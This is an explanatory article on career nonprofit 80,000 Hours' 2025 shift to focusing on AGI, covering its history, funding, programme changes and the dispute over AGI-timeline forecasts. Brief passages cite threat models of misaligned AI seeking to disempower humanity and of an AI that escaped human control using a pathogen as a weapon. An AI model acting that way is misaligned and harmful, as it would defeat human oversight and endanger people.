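# 80,000 Hours' 2025 decision to focus on the transition to AGI

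## What is 80,000 Hours, and how did it treat AI before 2025?

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Its staff publish research on global problems and related jobs, and they advise some readers individually. In March 2025 the organisation announced that it would focus its new effort on a single problem, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Until then it had covered many problems, although it had ranked the risks from AI first since 2016.

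### Origins and the tie to effective altruism

80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a 40-year career, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. The organisation argues on its "about" page that for most people this time is their best opportunity to have a positive effect on the world. Its founders, Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, were working out what to do with their own careers at Oxford when they presented their early ideas in a lecture in February 2011. Several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, and several asked the two to start an organisation. Todd and MacAskill started it later that year as a part-time project. According to *80,000 Hours*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, it was called High Impact Careers for about a year. A full-time team followed in 2012. Todd recalled in an interview on *The history of 80,000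 Hours* that the team's first office was an open balcony above a college dining hall.

The organisation developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its followers reach different answers. *What are the best ways to help others?*, an introduction on the movement's main website, mentions work on global poverty, animal suffering and catastrophic risks from AI. Such broad problems are called "cause areas". Someone who chooses among them by how much good the work does, with no prior loyalty to any, is "cause-impartial", a term 80,000 Hours applies to its own goal. A cause-impartial adviser may still recommend little outside one cause area if the comparison favours it strongly enough.

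80,000 Hours considers itself part of both the effective altruism and AI safety communities. It has long been a common way into effective altruism. For most of its history it was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, rather than a separate legal entity. Effective Ventures also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity.

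### Funding

80,000 Hours is free for readers and funded by philanthropists. Its *Our donors* page puts total donations at about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, listed thirteen grants to it worth about $39 million altogether, including $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. It filed all of them under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which means getting more people and organisations to work on the largest dangers. Open Philanthropy may have applied that label to the older grants retrospectively, but the label still suggests that it was not paying for neutral career advice and that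 a turn towards AI was consistent with the purpose of the grants.

### A gap in leadership, and independence

Todd ran the organisation for ten years. In May 2022 Todd, who had become less excited about parts of the day-to-day running, was succeeded as chief executive by Howie Lempel, then chief of staff (80,000 Hours, 2022). Lempel expected no major change of direction.

Six months later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent example of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He had also donated to 80,000 Hours before 2017. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours said that it regretted having held him up as a positive example. Its chief executive, Lempel, went on leave to run the British arm of Effective Ventures through the crisis, and Brenton Mayer stood in. In October 2023 Lempel decided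 not to come back because of a job at Open Philanthropy, according to the vacancy notice, *80,000 Hours is looking for a new CEO*.

80,000 Hours appointed Niel Bowerman as CEO in January 2024. Bowerman has a doctorate in climate physics, helped to set up 80,000 Hours in Oxford, and joined its staff in 2017. In between, according to 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman*, he was assistant director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he raised money for research on catastrophic risks from AI and biology. The selection committee, which included MacAskill, considered three internal candidates and dozens of external ones. Wiblin (2024), in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, wrote that the committee expected Bowerman to "shift [80,000 Hours'] strategy to keep up with events in the world".

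Outsiders can't easily tell how much the interim period delayed a decision about AI. In its later review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said that a series of temporary arrangements had made ambitious long-term plans harder, and that it had the stability to develop a strategic focus only after Bowerman's appointment. It announced its AGI focus fourteen months into Bowerman's term as chief executive.

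80,000 Hours announced in December 2023 that it would separate legally from Effective Ventures. The separation took effect on 1 April 2025, less than two weeks after the AGI announcement. A British nonprofit, 80,000 Hours Limited, now runs the programmes, and a British registered charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. The board of 80,000 Hours Limited, as 80,000 Hours (2025) introduced it, leaned strongly towards AI. Its members included a deputy director at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a former chief executive of METR, which tests what AI models can do, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. 80,000 Hours did not expect independence to change its programmes, and it presented the sharper focus on AI as a separate decision.

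### The programmes in 2024

The website, the oldest part of the service, holds the career guide, career reviews, and "problem profiles", each of which assesses one global problem and how to work on it. The podcast is mostly long interviews with experts on such problems. In the advising service, people talk through their plans one-to-one with an adviser, who may introduce them to others in the field. The job board lists selected jobs in which people can either do good directly or build useful skills.

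Headhunting, for a time called "sourcing", involves drawing up lists of suitable candidates for hiring managers. It ran from 2018 until January 2021, when the organisation paused it because early data suggested that advising did more good for the money. 80,000 Hours revived it in 2023, two years before the general change of strategy. It explained that this was partly because staff had come to think powerful AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with a quick effect more attractive. The organisation decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, and the programme's first head, Chana Messinger, started work in February 2025.

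| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $3.15 million | $10.38 million |
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast listening hours | 129,000 | 375,000 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 5,498 |
| Headhunting searches | no figure | 129 |

The staff figure includes the organisation's share of Effective Ventures' operations team. About $3 million of the 2024 spending went on marketing, which helps explain how the newsletter reached more than 560,000 subscribers. Advising reached far fewer people. The team received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held about one call for every seven, so the advisers' view of which problems mattered most could affect who got a call.

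### From many causes to AI in first place

80,000 Hours first focused on global health, according to Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. In its early years it also strongly emphasised earning to give, which can serve almost any cause, and from about 2015 it moved towards recommending direct work in research, advocacy and policy. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) gave several high-priority causes relative scores and explained how a few key judgement calls would change their order. Another early article, *The four big challenges*, listed AI risk alongside three other challenges, the last of which was research into how to do the most good. It already argued that AI risk was neglected, because tens of thousands of computer scientists were making machines more powerful while very few people were working on the dangers.

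In 2016 the organisation made its ranking more formal by scoring ten areas on importance (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how far extra work would help). Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the scale, on which every two points stand for a factor of ten, so a gap of six points means a thousandfold difference in the estimated value of extra work. Risks from AI ranked first. On the organisation's baseline assumptions, work on them was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in the developing world, which ranked last.

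On this scale, a two-point error makes an area look ten times better or worse than it is, and nobody could measure the importance or tractability of AI risk very precisely in 2016. 80,000 Hours offered a quiz that let readers vary the assumptions and see the results change. Still, the gap was so wide that AI would have stayed ahead of global health despite fairly large errors, at least for readers who accepted the general approach. Much of that approach rested on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists give great weight to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

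AI has stayed in first place since then, but the position of pandemics is less clear. 80,000 Hours says on its current list of problems that it has ranked both advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016. But according to Effective Altruism Concepts, the highest category in the 2016 ranking included only AI risk, promoting effective altruism, and research into priorities.

For years the worry behind the ranking was also fairly specific. The main AI profile dealt chiefly with the possibility that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. In 2022 Benjamin Hilton, then on the staff, wrote a new profile introducing existential risks from AI to readers who knew little about effective altruism. It was the longest and most detailed profile the organisation had published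 on any problem.

AI came first on the list, but it did not get a fixed share of the work. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* describes "varying amounts of investment over time and between programmes". Advisers were already giving priority to people interested in reducing the risks from AI, while the podcast still covered a variety of topics and the job board still listed posts in global health and animal welfare. In late 2023 the organisation still described its focus as problems that threaten the long-term future, and named pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI. Readers could find advice on any of these subjects, and could easily see that the staff thought AI mattered more than the others.

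### What the organisation means by AGI

Before 2025 the heading on the list was "risks from artificial intelligence". The new strategy was about AGI, a term people use for quite different thresholds. 80,000 Hours staff mainly use one from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who grade AI systems by how wide a range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the grades for general systems. An "emerging" AGI performs about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

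The staff have the "Competent AGI" grade in mind. The tasks are non-physical, so a system need not control a robot, but they include metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, which is a much higher bar than comparison with the average person. Morris and colleagues consider only performance. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, a system need not be conscious to qualify. It also need not be in real-world use, since legal or safety concerns might prevent the use of a capable system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, cited in the same work, object that the scheme treats generality as something a system either has or lacks, and propose five levels of it instead.

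In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd compares several other definitions. OpenAI's requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's requires AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), co-written by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models from 0% to 100% across ten abilities; GPT-5 scored 57%. 80,000 Hours' definition is among the easier ones to meet. A system that matched the median skilled worker on a wide range of tasks could still fall short of OpenAI's definition or Hinton's, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 is a weaker claim under 80,000 Hours' definition than under theirs.

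Transformative AI, a concept Todd credits to Holden Karnofsky, is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition depends on the AI's effects, not on how many kinds of work it can do, so a system that was superb at scientific research and poor at most other jobs might be transformative without being AGI. Staff at 80,000 Hours have similarly said that strategically important abilities might arrive before competent AGI does, for example if AI came to automate AI research. AI timelines are estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and "short" timelines put the date at roughly 2030 or sooner.

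## What did the 2025 announcement commit it to?

80,000 Hours announced its decision on 20 March 2025 in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025). The organisation said it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI, and would keep its existing content online. It explained briefly that AGI by 2030 was plausible, the risks were significant, and fairly little work had gone into reducing them. Most of the post describes what would change. Bowerman had shortened it from an internal strategy document, cutting the definition of AGI, and gave the definition only when a commenter questioned the evidence on timelines.

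### Four goals for 2025

80,000 Hours set itself four goals for the year. It would develop deeper views about the biggest risks from advanced AI and how to reduce them, by having staff spend more time learning and thinking about the subject. It would explain why and how people could help, through written resources, the podcast and the new video programme. It would connect more people to useful roles by expanding headhunting, approaching promising candidates directly and drawing attention to the best jobs on its board. It would also build a faster internal culture, with more automation and more staff, especially to produce content.

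None of these goals had a numerical target, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the organisation had met them. The goal of developing deeper views also shows that 80,000 Hours committed to AI while it was still working out which AI risks mattered most and what people should do about them.

The goals applied only to 2025, but 80,000 Hours intended the strategy to last for the foreseeable future and set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely path of AI, but did not list specific ones. One commenter suggested a firmer promise than the announcement made, under which 80,000 Hours would return to a broader focus if investment in AI or the performance of AI models fell below a stated level by 2030.

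### What would stop, shrink and stay

80,000 Hours told readers that it was "probably safe to assume" that it would release no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and that it would do "little to no investigation" into careers in other cause areas. It explained that it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first.

80,000 Hours would do less to build the effective altruism community and would set a higher bar for listing jobs outside AI. It might also promote its older articles on other topics less prominently. It acknowledged that this would leave other areas more neglected, and suggested that someone might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

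The existing articles, podcast episodes and career guide would stay online. In July 2026 the site menu of 80,000 Hours still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems". But in 2025 the organisation had promised to keep such material accessible; it did not promise to update it, and career advice goes out of date quickly. The organisation would also keep its name. Arden Koehler, who led the website, said in the comments that staff were still considering a separate site for AI but leaned slightly towards changing the main one. They had no plans for a separate organisation.

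80,000 Hours also said that it still did not think everyone trying to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

University groups and others who recommended the service wanted to know what the announcement meant in practice. On 4 April, Bowerman posted plans for each programme and stressed that they were tentative.

| Programme | Plan for work outside AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Website | Stop writing new content; keep the old content, with less promotion |
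| Podcast | About 20% of episodes, compared with about 60% over the previous two years |
| Advising | Still speak to people interested in other top problems, with a higher bar |
| Job board | Still list jobs, but probably fewer, and select more of them automatically |
| Headhunting | Little change, since the service already concentrated on AI |
| Video | Little or none expected; the programme was new and its strategy unsettled |

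The organisation treated its programmes differently because some took more time away from AI work than others. Adding a global health job to the board takes little time from the search for AI jobs, but someone who writes an article about global health could have written one about AI instead. The distinction is sensible, though it applies better to listing jobs than to finding them. Conor Barnes, who worked on the job board, pointed out that staff also spent time looking for new roles and assessing borderline ones, and that much of this time would now go to AI.

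### The test for new work

Staff would judge relevance by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work was related to AI. For example, a guide to getting a job in recommendation software would be entirely about AI but might do nothing to make it safer. Research on stopping engineered diseases might help a great deal, even if it barely mentioned AI.

For 80,000 Hours, making AI "go better" also meant more than preventing extinction. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, explained in the comments that the organisation used such phrases partly because it worried about harmful values becoming locked in. A colleague, Jess Binksmith, added that its definition of impact still included non-human sentient beings. An article about how advanced AI might affect farmed animals could therefore, in principle, fit the new focus.

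The announcement mentions several cases that show how the test might work. One is biosecurity, or protection against dangerous pathogens, which was relevant where AI made the danger worse. 80,000 Hours left advice on the rest of the field to others, though the two parts are hard to separate in practice. Its problem profile *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, which now includes figures for 2026, describes two links with AI. AI models could make it easier for people to create pathogens, and an AI system that had escaped human control could use a pathogen as a weapon or a threat.

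Many of the defences recommended in the profile would work regardless of who or what designed the pathogen. One example is a stockpile of reusable respirators for essential workers around the world, which researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity estimate would cost about $50 billion to maintain for 20 years. Advice on a career in making respirators could pass the test because respirators would weaken a weapon available to a hostile AI, or fail it as ordinary pandemic preparedness. Barnes said that the job board interpreted the new focus broadly enough to include biosecurity, nuclear security and even work that supports effective altruism itself.

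Mirror bacteria have a weaker connection with AI. They would be cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and nobody can make them yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. 80,000 Hours had recently updated its material to cover this danger, and in the announcement it asked, without answering, which updates of this kind were worth making "even if they're not directly related to AI". Fenwick said the organisation had made the update because the risks seemed "especially pressing", a reason that doesn't depend on a link to AI. The update came before the announcement, so it is weak evidence of how staff would apply the new rule. Still, the wording of the question suggests that 80,000 Hours was prepared to make exceptions for a sufficiently serious problem.

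The career guide could pass the test because of its indirect effects. Its advice applies to many causes, but 80,000 Hours expected a commercially published edition to get more people thinking about the impact of their careers, which would also serve the AI goals. This is a legitimate but generous use of the test, since almost anything that attracts thoughtful readers could qualify on the same grounds. The organisation raised a similar question about podcast guests who might bring in a large audience. It also had practical reasons to go ahead with the book, since it already had a publishing deal and the text was nearly ready.

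By March 2026 Todd had spent most of a year substantially revising the book, according to *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella and 80,000 Hours, 2026). The new edition has chapters on the most pressing AI risks and on the skills likely to be most valuable as AI advances. Bella and 80,000 Hours still described the book as "cause-agnostic", and explained that an entirely new book about careers in the age of AI would have taken about four times as long.

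### Was it a small change?

80,000 Hours argued that the shift was not that big at the most general level. It would still help people do good with their careers, choose its priorities cause-impartially, and rank the risks from AI first. But it also wanted the strategy to cause "real change" in its priorities and culture.

Both claims are fair, but the first depends on describing the organisation's purpose very broadly, since even a service devoted to a single problem can be cause-impartial. The new strategy also changed some teams' work more than others'. Headhunting already fitted it and advising nearly did, but the website and podcast teams would have to choose different subjects.

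For readers who had not yet settled on a cause, the change was larger than 80,000 Hours' description suggests. They would still get the organisation's ranking of problems, with much more material on the top one and older research on most of the others, but they could no longer expect it to keep investigating the alternatives.

Koehler saw the decision as "something of a continuation of a previous trend", because 80,000 Hours had long prioritised existential risks more than the effective altruism community as a whole did. Chana Messinger, the new head of video, wrote that the organisation had "been talking about this for more than a year". This account is second-hand, since Messinger had joined only the month before and had no part in the decision, but it would date the start of the discussion to around Bowerman's appointment in January 2024, or earlier.

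### The version on the organisation's own site

In April, 80,000 Hours published a version for the wider readership of its own website. The four goals, the test and the commitments were the same, almost word for word, and the main differences concerned effective altruism. After January 2026, the organisation changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in this version.

On the forum, the organisation asked "Are EA values still important?", answered "Yes!", and said it was still using those values to set its priorities, including in this decision. On its own site, it asked instead whether the shift represented a change in values, and answered "No — not at all." It said the principles of effective altruism had "deeply informed" what it called "our core values". It listed prioritisation, impartiality, careful thinking about which beings matter morally, open truth-seeking, and scope sensitivity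 (giving more weight to problems that affect more individuals). The site version also replaced the forum's phrase "EA-style ideas" with "our core ideas".

80,000 Hours also left a paragraph of thanks out of the website version. In that paragraph, which appeared on the forum, it said that effective altruism's focus on collaboration and truth-seeking had led people to press it on whether its plans matched its beliefs about AI timelines. This helps explain how the decision came about.

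Some of these edits suit readers who may never have heard of effective altruism. When a forum user asked whether 80,000 Hours would publicly distance itself from the movement, Binksmith replied that it planned to continue its existing approach. The revised wording makes the organisation sound more independent of the movement but does not disown the connection.

### The strategy in May 2026

80,000 Hours had promised to revisit its priorities after 2025. In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, a page dating from May 2026, 80,000 Hours kept the focus and described it more precisely. It now concentrates on "existential-scale issues" arising from advanced AI, and gives three examples:

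- misaligned AI systems, which might pursue goals of their own and seek to disempower humanity;
- extreme concentration of power, for instance if AI made it much easier for a small group to carry out a coup;
- biological risks that AI makes worse, such as help with designing a weapon.

The announcement mentioned AI's effect on biosecurity but did not list priority risks, so the 2026 page shows some progress towards the deeper views that 80,000 Hours had set out to develop. The page also resolves some of the uncertainty about biosecurity by making biological risks a core concern where AI contributes to them. Its examples do not include pandemics in general.

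The organisation calls these AI issues the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". In its pandemics profile it is more cautious, and guesses that catastrophic pandemics are somewhat less pressing than threats from advanced AI but "probably not massively less pressing". The two statements may be compatible, since the strategy page counts AI-enabled biological risks as AI issues. But readers could reasonably draw different conclusions about how much more pressing the AI issues are.

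80,000 Hours has kept its 2025 goals in a different form. Communicating about AI and helping people into relevant roles are now the two main parts of its strategy. Its account of how it works begins with developing views on which roles and interventions matter most, and its four top cultural values include a "fast, innovative, AI-focused internal culture". The podcast's stated aim is to produce "AI content", with no mention of the fifth of episodes that Bowerman had expected to cover other subjects. The descriptions of advising and the job board remain general. 80,000 Hours did not repeat its promises to keep older material online and to continue listing some jobs outside AI.

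The page also relies less on AGI arriving soon. 80,000 Hours argues for the focus partly on the grounds that AI systems able to do most economically valuable cognitive work will likely exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. It says it chose conservative timelines so that the document would not go out of date quickly, and that readers should not take them as its current forecast. It also says it is "cause-neutral" and would change its strategy and activities if it no longer considered making advanced AI go well the most pressing global problem. As in 2025, it does not say what evidence would change its mind.

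## Why did short AI timelines lead it to narrow its focus?

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years while still covering other problems, so the ranking alone doesn't explain why it narrowed its focus in March 2025. The staff had also come to think that AGI might arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. The argument that 80,000 Hours and Bowerman gave has four premises:

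1. AGI by 2030 is plausible.
2. There is a window in which people can influence AGI, before laws and norms settle.
3. 80,000 Hours can help more people use that window.
4. 80,000 Hours has too little capacity to cover AI well and also produce new work on other causes.

The announcement gives the first three as reasons for focusing and mentions capacity only later, to explain the higher bar for other topics. The whole argument also depends on the assumptions that advanced AI carries serious risks and that few people are working to reduce them.

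The claims about AGI and the window are empirical. AGI by 2030 is plausible only if AI can keep improving at roughly its recent pace for several more years, and if that is enough to match skilled people across most non-physical work. 80,000 Hours did not say how probable it considered this. Besides an early date, the claim about the window requires that the decisions governments and companies make around the arrival of AGI be hard to reverse, and that the people 80,000 Hours advises be able to improve them. The organisation stated this premise in a single sentence and gave no evidence for it, although the argument depends on it heavily, since working early would matter much less if the rules stayed easy to change.

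The claims about 80,000 Hours itself concern strategy, but facts could still prove them wrong. Its readers would have to reach useful jobs in time, and at least some of them would have to be people who would not have done so without its help. A student who began a doctorate in 2025 might not finish until about 2030, so short timelines favour people who already have relevant experience. Koehler hoped that the new focus would appeal to older people, who had been less drawn to the earlier messaging. Capacity was limited, so another article about AI would also have to do more good than a new article about a different problem. 80,000 Hours planned to hire, which could ease that constraint, but new writers take time to find and train.

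Staff also said they were narrowing the focus because the service did not reflect what they believed. Koehler thought the website was inconsistent with the possibility of short timelines. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, said that only about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 had focused on AI, which did not match the urgency the team felt. This mismatch is a good reason to make AI more prominent, but a weaker reason to stop producing other material, because a website can make its top priority clear and still cover several problems. Messinger agreed with a critic that the post alone did not "fully make the case".

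### The evidence cited in the announcement

80,000 Hours supported its view of timelines with a forecast on Metaculus, an analysis of the limits to scaling by the research group Epoch AI, the views of insiders at top AI companies, and a report from Convergence Analysis. It said it was not trying to defend that view fully in the announcement.

Shortly before the announcement, 1,499 people had contributed to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Their median date for AGI was April 2030, and the combined forecast gave a one-in-four chance that it would arrive before October 2026 and a one-in-four chance that it would arrive after April 2038. Later in 2025, the median moved to July 2032.

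Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that companies will probably be able to carry out training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of the decade. That would be a jump similar in size to the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. Electricity would probably be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips. The analysis supports the view that companies can keep adding computing power until 2030, but leaves open whether the resulting systems will be AGI.

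The insiders' views are harder to weigh because company leaders can see unreleased systems but gain from sounding confident. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article by Todd discussed below, compared them to cryptocurrency executives predicting the future of cryptocurrency. Another pointed out that Elon Musk had promised fully autonomous driving within about a year almost every year since 2015. Todd replied that such forecasts deserved some weight, though not deference, and that his argument did not depend on them.

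According to the announcement, the Convergence Analysis report discussed the arguments for and against short timelines in depth, and its author was about to join 80,000 Hours. When a commenter asked for better forecasts, Bowerman, the chief executive, mentioned a recent report by Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis, apparently the same one, and said, "I haven't read it". The report may well be good evidence, but it probably did little to shape his view.

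### Does the Metaculus question measure AGI?

David Mathers, a forum user who admired 80,000 Hours for doing something socially awkward because it thought it was right, strongly objected to its use of the Metaculus forecast. The objection concerned what would count as AGI. According to a copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single system must be able to:

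- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges ask hard questions to find out which participant is the computer;
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment;
- average at least 90% on a broad test of knowledge, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

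Mathers argued that a system could do all this without being able to replace a human knowledge worker. None of the tasks takes days or weeks, and none tests whether the system can learn new work as quickly as a person. AI models in early 2025 seemed weak at both long tasks and fast learning. A system that passed might be AGI, or only a year or two away from it, but Mathers called that "a highly substantive assumption" and thought 80,000 Hours should have left the forecast out.

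Bowerman agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI", and said it was in the post mainly to show how far the expectations of the organisation and others had shifted. According to a footnote that Bowerman had cut from the announcement, the Metaculus definition included robotics and left out long-term planning, but was the closest proxy Bowerman had found on a public prediction market. Mathers found this reassuring and did not know of a better forecast.

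The reply only partly answers the objection. A flawed proxy can show that expectations have changed, but the announcement cited the forecast as support for AGI arriving within several years, so the date itself has to be informative. Some of the change may also have come from rapid progress on the kinds of knowledge and programming tests included in the question. However, the definition can also make AGI look further away. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which 80,000 Hours published the same month, reviews forecasts and calls the definition both too strict and too lax. Because robotics lagged behind other areas of AI, a system might be able to do most remote jobs and still fail to build the model car.

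### The organisation's own case for AGI by 2030

Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030*, published in March 2025 as the first chapter of a new 80,000 Hours guide, gave a much fuller argument than the announcement. Todd preferred to look at what was driving AI progress and how long those causes could last before considering what experts thought.

Todd identified four drivers of AI progress. One was larger base models, which companies first train on huge amounts of text. Each year, the computing power used for the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold, and better algorithms had made each unit of it about three times as effective. "Effective" computing power had therefore grown roughly twelvefold a year. If this continued, a company could repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by about 2028 for around $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

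Another driver was training models to reason. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its reasoning, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2023 GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1, which had received this training, scored 70%, about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant fields. Todd's third driver was giving such models longer to think about each question, which also improved their results.

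The last was the development of agents, systems that use tools and memory to carry out a series of steps. Todd explained why agents might improve suddenly. If a system completes each step correctly 90% of the time, it has about a 12% chance of completing all 20 steps of a task correctly. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 82%.

To estimate where this might lead, Todd relied heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. The best models at the time could complete tasks of just under an hour, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that rate would lead to tasks of about 85 hours, or two working weeks, by the end of 2028. But since 2024 the doubling time had been closer to four months, which would lead to tasks of about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time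 work, by the same date. The forecast therefore depends greatly on which period's growth rate is used. It also depends on whether success at the measured tasks, mostly in software, carries over to other jobs.

Todd then argued that the drivers could not continue at the same rate for long. Making training runs another ten times larger after 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and AI chips might need 40% of US electricity. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make perhaps five times as many AI chips by using capacity then devoted mostly to phones, but making fifty times as many would require an enormous building programme. The supply of researchers would also run short. AI progress would slow between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI was by then earning enough money, or doing enough of the research, to overcome these limits.

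2030 matters so much in the argument because Todd thought the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would peak around 2027 and might be ten times lower by the mid-2030s. Many people instead assume that if the date is uncertain, AGI is about as likely to arrive in the late 2030s as in the late 2020s. If Todd is right, much of the total probability falls within a few years, and an organisation that waits for better evidence may miss them.

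Todd's article also sets out a strong opposing case. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones that require a lot of context, because nobody can quickly check the answers and use them for training. Many jobs consist largely of such work. If writing code takes up half of a software engineer's time, a tenfold speed-up in coding only roughly doubles the engineer's output. AI companies might then earn too little to pay for the next round of training. Todd replies mainly that METR has found a trend towards AI completing longer tasks, and that it may be possible to break long projects into shorter parts.

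Todd gave even odds to transformative AI by about 2030 and to a slowdown, but said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". He mainly had in mind AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. He said AI that could do almost all remote work better and more cheaply than people might take longer, so the even odds don't translate directly into a probability for AGI as 80,000 Hours defined it. In 80,000 Hours' updated article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he gave a fast scenario a 40% chance in October 2026.

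### What other forecasters thought

In the accompanying review, 80,000 Hours compared five groups and found that none was especially reliable.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Main weaknesses, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentives to hype; too optimistic in the past |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Seem unusually interested in AI |
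| Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Also unusually interested in AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 | Less knowledge of AI; some forecasts already proved wrong |

The groups used different definitions, so the dates are only roughly comparable. The researchers' answers also changed a lot with the wording. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance of being able to automate all occupations by 2079. The review concludes that expert opinion can't establish or rule out AGI before 2030. It argues that this is enough for concern, just as passengers should worry if 30% of experts think their plane will explode. The comparison supports taking precautions, but it doesn't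 show how many of its other activities an organisation should give up.

One critic of Todd's article thought it emphasized experts who agreed with its thesis and played down those who disagreed. The criticism applies more to the article's opening, which quotes three company leaders, than to the review, which plainly states the weaknesses of all five groups.

### The dispute over the 2022 tournament

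A separate argument under the announcement concerned the superforecasters in the last row. One commenter, Maxtandy, considered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) one of the better sources available, and took it to show that wildly transformative outcomes were unlikely in the short or medium term. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament over four months in 2022. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), it brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. It rewarded accuracy and good written explanations.

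Fenwick replied that a lot had happened since 2022. Fenwick also quoted Ezra Karger, an economist who had worked on the tournament, as saying on the organisation's podcast that both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to progress very quickly (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. As Fenwick understood it, the tournament used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus, where the forecast had moved from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030. Metaculus also had over 1,500 forecasters, while about 30 superforecasters answered the tournament's question.

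Two details weaken this reply. Hadshar notes that the tournament used only some of the Metaculus criteria and set a lower bar. For example, it had no robotics test and instead required the system to learn an old Atari game. The Metaculus median had already fallen to 2040 by the end of October 2022, when the tournament closed. So the superforecasters' forecast was twenty years later than Metaculus's at the same time, even though their test was easier, and the passage of time can't explain that gap.

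Fenwick was still right that the forecasts were old. They closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the superforecasters might have changed their dates considerably if asked again in 2025. Their answers were also hard to reconcile. They expected the advanced system by 2060, but in a survey afterwards gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply, or transform the world to a similar extent, by 2070. They were very sceptical about the period that mattered most to 80,000 Hours, giving a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The tournament's AI specialists gave 9%, though only five of them answered.

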